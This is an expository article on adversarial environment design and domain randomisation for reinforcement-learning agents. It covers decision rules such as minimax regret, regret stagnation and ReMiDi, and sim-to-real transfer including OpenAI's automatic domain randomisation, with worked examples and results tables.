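# Adversarial environment design and domain randomisation: finding an agent's weaknesses and training against them

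## Background: agents, levels and the problem of rare failures

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, and they often fail in situations that were rare or absent in training. Domain randomisation and adversarial environment design address this problem through the choice of simulated training environments. Domain randomisation draws environments at random from a distribution that does not depend on the agent's performance. In adversarial environment design, a program picks, edits or builds environments that expose the agent's current weaknesses, and the agent trains on those.

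### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. For a walking robot, the observation might be its joint angles, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward a small bonus for each bit of forward progress. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, or into a probability for each possible action. In nearly all the work described here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

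One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is the return. Later rewards usually count for less. The discounted return is the sum Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a little below 1. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) set γ to 0.995 for agents in mazes, so a reward 100 steps away was worth about 61% of an immediate one.

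Chance affects both the environment and the policy's actions, so the same policy can earn different returns in two attempts at the same task. Policies are therefore judged by their expected return. A value function gives a policy's expected return from a particular situation onwards, and a second neural network typically learns to estimate it during training. Most studies in this field train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function predicted and less likely if they turned out worse, while limiting how far one update can move the policy.

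### How a good average hides a failure

A level is one fully specified environment, such as a maze with fixed walls, start and goal. Developers normally train and judge an agent by its average return over many levels. An agent that fails on one level in a thousand scores almost as well as one that never fails, so training does little to correct the failure.

Dennis and colleagues built a small example in which choosing a policy by its average score leads to the wrong choice. The example has six policies and five levels, and a score of 75 or more counts as success.

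| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Policy A never fails, but every other policy has a higher average score despite failing on one level in five. Changing how often each level comes up cannot give A the highest average. On any single level, the scores of B to F add up to 400, a mean of 80, so under any weighting of the levels at least one of them averages 80 or more, while A still averages 75.

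The numbers are artificial, but trained agents show the same pattern. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, a task on which such agents had reached human-level average performance. They optimised the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, and found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which the agents never reached the goal. The failures carried over to other agents, including ones with quite different network architectures, so bad luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation.

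Testing on more random levels is a poor way to find rare failures. If an agent fails on one level in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random levels will find no failures about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is roughly 0.90).

### Simulators with free parameters

To look for such levels, or to train on them, a developer needs a simulator with some adjustable features, such as where the walls stand, how high the steps are and how much friction the floor has. Each combination of settings is a level, and the level space is the set of all levels these settings allow. A generator is anything that proposes levels, from a random sampler to a trained neural network. Dennis and colleagues coined the term unsupervised environment design for automatically choosing training levels in response to the current student, the agent in training.

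The formal version builds on the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. Partial observability adds a set of observations O and a function I that maps each state to what the agent observes. The last addition is Θ, the set of possible settings of the free parameters. The result is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or underspecified POMDP:

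M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, with T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

Here Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states, and T gives the distribution of the next state for each combination of current state, action and parameters. Choosing one setting θ from Θ turns the underspecified environment into a level, and the value of policy π on that level is V(π, θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where E denotes the expected value. Dennis and colleagues allow θ to change at every time step, which covers an adversary that pushes on a robot's joints while it moves. In a maze, θ is the layout, which stays fixed for the whole episode.

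Partial observability matters because two levels can look the same to the agent but require different behaviour. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows three mazes with nearly the same opening view. In the first, two directions lead to the goal; in the second, the goal is to the left; in the third, a wall blocks the left-hand path. No fixed reaction to the opening view works in all three, so the agent has to explore and remember where it has been. The maze studies therefore give the agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next.

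Zero-shot transfer is performance on levels or machines that the agent never trained on, with no further training. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on mazes of 15 × 15 cells and then tested them in mazes of 51 × 51. Their method reached the goal in 53% of attempts, against 25% for the next best. Transfer scores can also reveal differences between agents that perform about equally on levels like those used in training. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared two training schemes on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. On random terrain of the kind used in training, the schemes succeeded on 61.6% and 62.3% of levels. On structured terrain that neither had trained on, such as regular stairs and trenches, they succeeded on 38.6% and 45.8%.

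### The three recurring test environments

The maze is a grid of 15 × 15 cells, with a border wall that leaves 13 × 13 = 169 cells free. The generator places the goal, the student's starting position and up to a set number of blocks, usually 25 or 50. It can wall off the goal, so some levels have no solution. The student can turn left, turn right or step forward. It sees only a small patch of the grid, which is 5 × 5 cells in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues and 7 × 7 in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). In the 7 × 7 version, a student that reaches the goal after T steps earns 1 − T/250, so a 50-step route earns 0.8, and a student that has not arrived after 250 steps earns nothing. The usual transfer tests are layouts that people designed to be difficult, including a grid of sixteen rooms, a spiral labyrinth, and a branching maze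 that forces the student to back out of dead ends.

**CarRacing.** The student drives a lap of a closed track using steering, gas and brake, and sees the car from above in a 96 × 96 pixel image. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt an existing simulator so that a generator can draw the track. The generator chooses up to 12 control points that define a Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends only on those points. The track is divided into L tiles. The student gains 1000/L the first time it drives over each tile and loses 0.1 at every time step, so it receives reward throughout the lap, whereas in the maze it receives reward only at the end. To test transfer, the researchers copied 20 Formula One circuits, all too intricate to reproduce with 12 control points.

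In **BipedalWalker**, a two-legged robot has to walk across broken ground in a two-dimensional world. It receives 24 numbers from its distance sensors, joints and foot contacts, does not know its own position, and controls four motors. Parker-Holder and colleagues used eight terrain parameters: a minimum and a maximum each for the height of stumps, the height of stairs and the width of pits, plus the number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground. Some experiments leave out the stairs and use only the other five. The parameters set ranges and a random seed determines the actual terrain, so a level is a parameter setting together with a seed. The student earns reward for forward progress and loses 100 if it falls. According to *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a full crossing within the limit of 2,000 steps typically returns more than 300, and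 that study counts a terrain as solved from 230. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that, because of the penalty for falling, a student on terrain that is too hard may learn to keep its balance and give up on walking.

All three are small and take little compute to simulate, which partly explains their popularity, but it is unclear how well rankings from them apply elsewhere. Gilewicz and colleagues ran fourteen training schemes on five simulated four-legged robots, using eight terrain parameters of their own. No scheme was in the leading group on every robot and every set of test levels.

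### Finding failures and training against them

Work in this field has two purposes, often pursued with similar methods. The first is to test a finished agent, whose weights no longer change, by searching the level space for levels on which it fails, as in the maze study by Ruderman and colleagues. Any failure found shows that the agent's worst case is at least that bad, but finding none shows much less, since the search may have missed the levels where the agent fails.

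The other job is to improve an agent that is still learning. The generator supplies levels, and the student trains on them. The levels that the student finds hard change during training, because a level that once defeated it may become easy, and a skill it learned early can fade. The levels also have to be useful to learn from. A maze with no route to the goal defeats all students but teaches them nothing, which is one reason many of these methods look for levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the student gets there.

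One technique can both find an agent's weaknesses and help train against them. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for worlds in which agents earned far less, or far more, reward than their reported average. They then used the same method to change the mix of worlds that agents trained on, which changed the behaviour the agents learned. Once an agent has trained on the failures that a search found, its success on those levels is weak evidence that it will succeed on levels the search missed. A developer therefore needs fresh levels, ideally from a different kind of search, to check whether the training fixed the problem.

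### The limit set by the level space

Every guarantee in this literature covers only the level space Θ that the designer supplied. Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds on every level in Θ where success is possible. If the parameters of a maze set only the walls, the start and the goal, no setting gives a slippery floor or a door that closes behind the agent. No generator can produce such a level, so a search will not find the hazard and the student will not train against it. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to give robust policies if the parameters do not match the conditions the agent will face, and that choosing the parameters well can be hard.

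BipedalWalker is a partial example. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained students in the five-parameter version, which has no stairs, and then tested them on single obstacles. Students trained with their best method solved 73% of the rough-ground tests, 61% of the pits and 44% of the stumps, but only 12% of the stairs. The missing parameters probably do not explain the whole gap, because stairs were still the hardest of the four obstacles when the same researchers trained students with all eight parameters. The average return was 92 on stairs and between 133 and 249 on the other obstacles.

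Agents sometimes cope with levels outside the level space used in training. In CarRacing, students that trained by replaying difficult tracks averaged a return of 534 on the Formula One circuits, compared with 341 for students that trained on random tracks. Neither group's level space included any of these circuits. This experimental result is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it.

The size of the space can matter as much as the method. With up to 25 blocks per maze and 250 million training steps, Jiang and colleagues found that students trained on random mazes averaged a return of 0.4 on the test mazes, and 0.0 on the two branching ones. With up to 50 blocks and 500 million steps, students trained on random mazes solved almost all the test mazes. Longer training may explain some of the difference, but the researchers attribute it mainly to the extra blocks, which let random sampling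 produce more structured mazes.

Adding every parameter that might matter can also add many levels that are useless for training. When Gilewicz and colleagues sampled terrain from the full range of their parameters, the best scheme solved 19% of levels on the Go1 and no more than 5% on three of the other robots. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's instructions as well as its surroundings, and most of their random combinations were impossible, such as an order to open a red door in a level with no doors. Students that trained on those random combinations learned to solve almost none of the problems.

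## Choosing what the generator should aim for: average, worst case or regret

A program that chooses training levels needs a rule for which levels to prefer, and the rule shapes the policy the student learns. Dennis and colleagues treat this as a decision under ignorance, a problem from decision theory in which a person knows the possible states of the world and what each option would yield in each state, but has no probabilities for the states. Here the options are policies, the states are levels, and the yield is V(π, θ), the expected return of policy π on level θ.

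### Three rules for deciding without probabilities

Equal weighting picks the policy with the highest average return across levels. It goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who called for treating outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the policy with the highest return on its worst level. Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret on any level is smallest. The regret of policy π on level θ is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), the best achievable return on that level minus the policy's own return.

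| Rule | Policy it picks | Levels the generator looks for | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting (Laplace) | Highest average of V(π, θ) | No preference | Domain randomisation |
| Maximin (Wald) | Highest minimum of V(π, θ) | Lowest return for the student | Worst-case ("minimax") adversary |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Lowest maximum of V*(θ) − V(π, θ) | Highest regret for the student | PAIRED, which uses a second agent's return in place of V*(θ) |

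The two adversarial methods are zero-sum games, in which the generator gains exactly what the student loses. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the student's policy satisfies the matching rule, but training isn't guaranteed to reach one.

The correspondence extends beyond these three rules. Dennis and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions, designing environments is the same problem as making decisions under ignorance. The main assumption, which is weak, is that a rule never ranks one policy above another whose worst return is higher than the first one's best. Suppose a rule meets this condition and also ranks two policies equally whenever both always earn the same fixed return. In a finite setting, following that rule is equivalent to maximising average return over some distribution of levels, provided that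 the distribution can depend on the policy.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four levels and three policies, with these returns:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | **0.55** | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.525 | 0 | **0.3** |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** | 0.9 |
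| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | | | |

Each rule picks a different policy. X has the highest average because it is excellent on levels 1 and 2, despite its poor result on level 3. Z has the best worst case only because it gets 0.1 on level 4, where X and Y get nothing, and it gives up most of the available return on the other levels. Y has the smallest maximum regret, the 0.3 that it gives up on levels 1 and 2. Its regret on level 4 is only 0.1, because that is the best achievable return there.

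The comparison covers only these three policies, each used on its own. A student that chose between X and Y at random before each episode, with probabilities 3/8 and 5/8, would have a maximum expected regret of about 0.19, lower than that of any of the three.

None of the rules is obviously correct. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules axiomatically, by listing properties that a sensible rule should have and checking which rules have them. Small changes to the table show a weakness in each of the three rules.

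The result of equal weighting depends on how the designer counts levels. If the simulator also contains a mirror image of level 3, on which every policy does as well as on the original, X's average falls to 0.48 and Y's rises to 0.56. The choice moves from X to Y even though the added level tests nothing new. Real simulators have the same problem, since sampling a floor's friction uniformly from a range gives a different mix of levels from sampling its logarithm uniformly.

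The policy that the worst-case rule selects depends on rewards that no policy can influence. If every policy receives a bonus of 1 on level 4, the lowest returns become 0.2 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.1 for Z, and the rule selects Y instead of Z.

Adding a policy that nobody would pick can change which policy minimax regret chooses. If a new policy W returns 1.4 on level 1 and 0 elsewhere, its largest regret is 1, so it is a bad choice, but it raises the best achievable return on level 1. Y's largest regret therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while X's stays at 0.5, so minimax regret now chooses X instead of Y. In training, too, the best achievable return on a level may come from a policy that suits only that level, and this causes the most serious problem with regret.

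### Why a worst-case adversary builds unsolvable levels

An adversary that gains whenever the student loses can maximise its payoff by making the level impossible, for example by walling off the goal in the maze. Every student then earns nothing, however much it trains. Because all of the student's attempts earn the same reward, they give no evidence about which actions were better.

Dennis and colleagues saw this happen with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their adversary applied extra torques to its joints at every time step. Over the first 300 training iterations, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. At full strength, the worst-case adversary could make the task unsolvable, and it held the student's reward at zero for the rest of training. An adversary with a regret objective kept the task feasible, and its students coped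 better when the researchers varied mass and friction. In the mazes, students trained against the worst-case adversary succeeded in 10% of attempts at a hand-designed labyrinth and none at a second test maze, compared with 40% and 18% for students trained against the regret adversary.

Regret removes the adversary's incentive to wall off the goal. In a maze with no route to the goal, the student's return and the best achievable return are both zero, so regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing. Levels the student has already mastered also have almost no regret. The adversary therefore gains most from levels that some policy can do well on but the student cannot yet.

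The worst-case rule still makes sense if a low return is a disaster even when no agent could have done better, and if the designer can either keep unsolvable levels out of the level space or limit the adversary's strength. In the worked example, Z would be the right choice if any return below 0.1 meant a broken robot.

### What minimax regret guarantees

The strongest argument for minimax regret is a theorem by Dennis and colleagues. It has four conditions:

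- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, with F_max below S_min.
- Successes differ from each other by less than the gap between success and failure: S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max.
- So do failures: F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max.
- Some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any minimax-regret policy also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

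Let C = S_min − F_max, and consider a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Its return and the best achievable return are both successes on solvable levels and both failures on unsolvable ones, so its regret is always less than C. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore also less than C. A policy that fails on even one solvable level earns at most F_max there, when at least S_min was achievable. Its regret on that level is at least C, so it cannot be a minimax-regret policy.

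In the earlier example with six policies, policy A never fails and has a maximum regret of 25, while each of the others has a maximum regret of 100. Minimax regret therefore selects A, a choice that no weighting of the levels could produce.

The worst-case rule has no such guarantee. For example, a policy might score 100 on a solvable level but lose 1 point for trying on an unsolvable one. A policy that does nothing scores 0 on both, so its worst case is better.

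The usual maze reward does not meet the theorem's conditions on the reward. A student that reaches the goal after T steps earns 1 − T/250, so a very slow success earns close to 0, like a failure, and a quick one earns close to 1. If the shortest route in a maze takes 200 steps, a student that never finds the goal has a regret of only 0.2. It would have more regret if it took 60 unnecessary steps in an easy maze. Leaving discounting aside, a reward of 1 − 0.4 × T/250 would satisfy the theorem, because every success would earn at least 0.6 and no two successes would differ by more than 0.4. The conditions also exclude a student that reaches the goal in only half its attempts, because its expected return falls between the range for failures and the range for successes.

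### Regret that no student can remove

The theorem's last condition fails when two levels look identical to the student but require different actions. No single policy can then succeed on both. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that such levels can halt learning.

Their main example is a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of one arm, where the student cannot see it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong arm gives −1. If the student turns left with probability p, its expected return is 2p − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2p when it is on the right. A policy made for the particular maze would get 1, so the student's regret is 2 − 2p on the left-hand maze and 2p on the right-hand one. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.5, where both equal 1, and further training cannot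 reduce it.

Suppose the level space also includes ordinary mazes, where the student earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, even for a student that never solves one. A generator that maximises regret will therefore end up sampling only the T-mazes, each half the time, although the student can improve only on the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

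The student at that point satisfies minimax regret, but so does a student that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze, since its worst-case regret is also 1. Minimax regret ranks them equally, so which one training produces depends on chance and the starting weights. Scoring levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is now the student's success rate, wouldn't help either, because a coin toss succeeds half the time, which gives the T-mazes the highest possible score.

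### Refining the rule

Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax-regret guarantee and use the remaining freedom to improve the student elsewhere. Their objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, comes from solving a series of games:

1. Solve the ordinary regret game. This gives a policy and a set of levels that the adversary samples.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those levels.
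3. Remove those levels and let a new adversary choose among the rest. The student again minimises its largest regret, but may change its behaviour only for histories that step 2 left open.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversaries have between them sampled every level.

In the example, the first game fixes the student's behaviour in the T-mazes as a coin toss. Ordinary mazes look different, so the student can still learn to solve them in the second game.

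In each round, the student's regret on the levels already removed stays the same, because its behaviour there cannot change. Its largest regret on the remaining levels can fall but not rise, because it can always keep the old policy. The final policy therefore still has the smallest possible worst-case regret over the whole level space.

The word "Bayesian" refers to a related idea in game theory, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires sensible play even in situations that would never arise in equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues prove that in every situation their policy can reach, it acts as if it held a belief about which level it was in, updated that belief by Bayes' rule and chose the best action given that belief.

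The simpler repair of requiring minimax regret afresh from every point in an episode fails, as a betting example shows. The student is in level A or level B, sees a signal that is correct 99% of the time, and must then bet $100 on which level it is in. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average, so its regret on either level is $2. But if it recalculates after seeing the signal, both levels are still possible, and the minimax-regret choice is a coin toss because minimax regret ignores how likely each level is. A student that always tosses a coin wins nothing on average, so its regret is $100. The refined objective avoids this problem because it changes behaviour only for histories that have not yet occurred.

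The drawback is that if a later level starts out looking like an earlier one, the student must act as it did in the earlier one until it can tell the two apart, even when a different action would have been better. Its worst-case regret is therefore the lowest possible under that restriction, which may be higher than the lowest possible without it.

### How well the refinement works

Beukman and colleagues built ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) for this objective. It builds on an existing replay method, which generates random levels, stores those with the highest regret in a level buffer and trains the student on them. ReMiDi runs this method for a fixed number of iterations and then starts a new buffer. The new buffer excludes any level on which the student's whole history matches its history on a level from an earlier buffer. ReMiDi trains the same network throughout, but updates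 it only on the parts of an episode that differ from earlier levels. This only approximately preserves the old behaviour, since a change to shared weights can still affect it. The maze experiments used four buffers and the lever and robot experiments used two, far too few to cover every level.

The simplest test had six levels, each with one decision between two actions. When every level had its own observation, ordinary regret training found the best action on all six. In a second version, the levels shared observations in pairs. In the pair with the largest rewards, the right action earned 1 and the wrong one earned −1, but the right action differed between the two levels. The generator soon sampled only the highest-regret levels, and the student did not reach the best possible regret on the other pairs. A suitable mix of the two actions would have reduced the largest regret on those pairs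 to 0.175. ReMiDi reached the best possible regret on every pair.

A game with 64 levers, one of them correct, shows that a student can satisfy minimax regret and still fail at an easy task. On some levels the student sees which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Random guessing is the best policy on the hidden levels and has a regret of about 19.7, while ignoring a visible answer has a regret of at most 2. Regret-based replay therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. Its students and ReMiDi's both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, as expected. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled the correct lever, while those trained with regret-based replay failed.

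When the level space included T-mazes, regret-based replay trained almost exclusively on them and did poorly on the usual test mazes, while ReMiDi did better. ReMiDi also did better when the generator could blank out the student's observations, but the results were less stark. Students that had trained almost entirely with blanked-out observations still solved many of the test mazes.

In the robot experiments, some levels asked the robot to walk forward while a disturbance scaled its motor commands. Others asked it to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of plus or minus 10,000. The researchers then measured the return from walking without disturbances, averaged over ten training runs:

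| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of high-regret levels | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay of low-return levels | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The differences are large, but the researchers designed all these environments to contain irreducible regret, and a reward of 10,000 for a blind guess is extreme. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level. Another reason is that practical methods only estimate regret, and a poor estimate may miss the irreducible part. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

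ReMiDi also has to check whether a history could have come from an earlier set of levels. The original experiments could do this exactly because their environments were deterministic. In a noisy simulator, a developer would have to record the random seed as part of the level or train a model to estimate the probability. The theory also assumes a finite level space and games that reach equilibrium, and neither assumption holds for a neural network learning to control a robot.

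### When the developer knows where the agent will work

All three rules ignore how often each level comes up in actual use. That is reasonable if the frequencies are unknown, but developers often have some information about them. A warehouse operator, for example, may have months of records of how objects lie in the bins. If P(θ) is the probability of meeting level θ in use, the natural objective is the average return under those probabilities, Σ P(θ)V(π, θ). Training for minimax regret instead can make this average much lower.

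In the worked example, suppose that level 3 comes up once in 100 episodes, level 4 never does, and levels 1 and 2 account for the rest. X then averages 0.992 and Y averages 0.7, so choosing Y gives up almost 30% of the return to protect against a rare level on which X still earns something. The loss is larger in the T-mazes. If the goal is on the left in 90% of real cases, always turning left averages 0.8, while the minimax-regret coin toss averages zero.

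Dennis and colleagues accept that automatic environment design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test environment, as in many games, or can easily list the important cases. A student can score well on average and still fail seriously in some cases, but if the average uses the right probabilities, the reward is often at fault. If the penalty for a fall matches the operator's repair costs, the average already gives rare falls their proper weight.

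Even if the developer knows how likely each level is in deployment and will judge the student by its average, the student may learn faster from hard levels that the generator picks than from random samples. Under partial observability, however, such a curriculum can teach the student the wrong odds. If it shows left and right goals equally often, the student learns to choose between them at random, even if one is more common in deployment. Beukman and colleagues describe two methods that use information about deployment to counter such problems. SAMPLR, from 2022, lets the curriculum shift but trains the student on imagined transitions that follow the true probabilities of whatever the student cannot see. It assumes that the generator keeps sampling everything that can occur in reality, which fails if the generator settles on a few levels with irreducible regret. DRED, from 2024, uses a small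 sample of levels from the target distribution to guide the generation of new ones, so the developer needs examples of the conditions the agent will face but no formula for their probabilities.

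## Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation trains an agent on many versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real machine will behave like one of them. According to *FADA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, the method is now standard for teaching these robots to walk and to control their whole bodies.

### The procedure

A developer starts by listing the ways in which the simulator may differ from reality. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish two types of randomisation. Dynamics randomisation varies physical properties such as masses, joint friction and contact forces. Visual randomisation varies what a camera sees, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds. Developers often vary sensor noise and the delay between a command and the movement as well. The usual procedure has five steps:

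1. Build a simulator and calibrate it with measurements from the real machine.
2. Choose the parameters to vary and set a range for each.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a value for each parameter. Most values stay fixed until the episode ends, but some sensor noise changes at every time step.
4. Train the policy to get the highest average return over these draws.
5. Run the finished policy on the real machine without further training.

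Step 4 maximises E[V(π, θ)], where θ is drawn from the chosen distribution p. If p is uniform, this is the equal-weighting rule. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same objective and treats the choice of p as a separate design problem.

The ranges can be quite modest. *SimVLA* (2026) trained a mobile robot in simulated kitchens with these settings, among others:

| Quantity | Values drawn |
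|---|---|
| Camera rotation error | −5° to 5° |
| Static friction coefficient | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Dynamic friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Restitution (bounciness) | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Gains of the joint controller | Normal value times a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 |

Ranges that look reasonable individually can produce odd combinations. Independent draws from the two friction ranges would make dynamic friction higher than static friction in 30% of episodes, but on most real surfaces it is lower. A developer may want to exclude such cases.

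Visual randomisation often uses a library of images instead of a numerical range. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained under 920 lighting conditions and with 957 surface textures. Its developers matched the simulated camera to the real one, then varied the simulated camera's position slightly to allow for the remaining error. They found that randomisation significantly improved transfer, although they had not tuned the ranges extensively.

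The agent can't observe friction or mass directly, but it can often infer them from how the machine responds. Many policies therefore use a recurrent network, as in the maze studies. If a block slips early on, such a policy can tighten the grip for the rest of the episode.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If a range is too narrow, the real machine may lie outside it, so the agent meets conditions it never trained on. Too wide a range forces the agent to cope with machines that don't exist. For example, a robot trained on surfaces from ice to rubber may learn to walk cautiously on rubber in case it is ice. According to *FADA*, broad randomisation often produces overly conservative policies.

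Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured how much both errors hurt performance on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with hidden settings stood in for reality. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the developer's initial guess was 1.0 for each. They either randomised around this guess or first estimated the two values from test runs on the hidden pendulum. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

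| Training settings | Return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no randomisation | −771 |
| Initial guess, ±50% | −764 |
| Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 test runs, no randomisation | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 test runs, no randomisation | −337 |

The ±50% range around the guess never included the true mass, and the range from 0.3 to 3.0, which included the true pendulum's parameters, was statistically no better. Using ten test runs to estimate the parameters helped far more than either range. Once the researchers had an estimate, adding ±50% randomisation around it lowered the return by 165 to 198 points, and even ±20% lowered it by 18 to 35. Randomisation without measurements helped significantly only when the researchers moved the hidden pendulum further from the guess, to a mass of 2.5 and a length of 2.0.

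These conditions favour measurement, because only two values were unknown and the simulator used exactly the right equations. Real machines have loose gears, delays and contact forces that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Training lasted 75,000 steps, which may also have been too short for the widest ranges. Rizvi and Tomar advise measuring what can be measured and randomising over the remaining uncertainty.

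### From minimal simulations to a robot hand

Domain randomisation was in use before it had that name. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design controllers for small robots. In his "radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis" of 1997, he proposed that a simulator needs to model only the features on which the desired behaviour depends, and that everything else should vary unpredictably from trial to trial. A controller that exploits an unrealistic detail then fails in simulation, and evolution discards it.

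Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the term domain randomisation in 2017, when they trained a neural network to locate objects in simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They then used the network on real images. Around the same time, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a controller for a small drone entirely on rendered scenes. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues extended the approach to physical dynamics in 2018, with a robot arm that pushed an object to a target.

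Also in 2018, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to requested orientations with a robot hand. OpenAI randomised friction, the appearance of objects and other properties of the simulation. The policy worked on the real hand, but the developers had to repeatedly adjust the randomisation ranges manually and test the results on the robot.

### Automatic domain randomisation

OpenAI automated that adjustment in its next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Automatic domain randomisation starts from one calibrated simulator and widens a range when the student copes at its edge. It works as follows:

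1. Set both ends of every range to the calibrated value.
2. Pick a parameter at random, and pick the lower or upper end of its range with equal probability. Fix the parameter at that end and draw the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and add its score to a list for that end of the range. For the hand, the score is the number of successes in the episode.
4. When the list is long enough, average the scores and clear it. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
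5. Between these tests, train on episodes in which every parameter comes from its current range.

The student therefore begins with an easy problem, which gets harder as the student improves. OpenAI's researchers also hypothesised that if the simulators become too varied for the network to memorise a solution for each, it might have to learn a general way of adapting to an unfamiliar machine while operating it.

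The method was tested on the block task before the cube. Each policy got ten trials on the real hand, and a trial ended when the hand achieved 50 successes in a row, dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Ranges | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
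| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, larger scale | Longer | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, largest scale | Longer | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

The two policies that trained for 13.8 days had the same network and training settings. They scored almost equally in simulation, but on the real hand the policy with automatic ranges averaged about five times as many successes as the other. Its ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, averaged over the parameters on a logarithmic scale. The two larger runs had wider ranges still, but they also had more training, so their results don't isolate the effect of width.

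The comparison is somewhat unfair to hand-set ranges, because OpenAI had changed both the simulator and the robot since 2018 without retuning the ranges. Its old policy had averaged 18.8 successes on the original set-up, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again. A careful engineer might have closed some of the gap by retuning them, but the automatic rule avoids that manual work.

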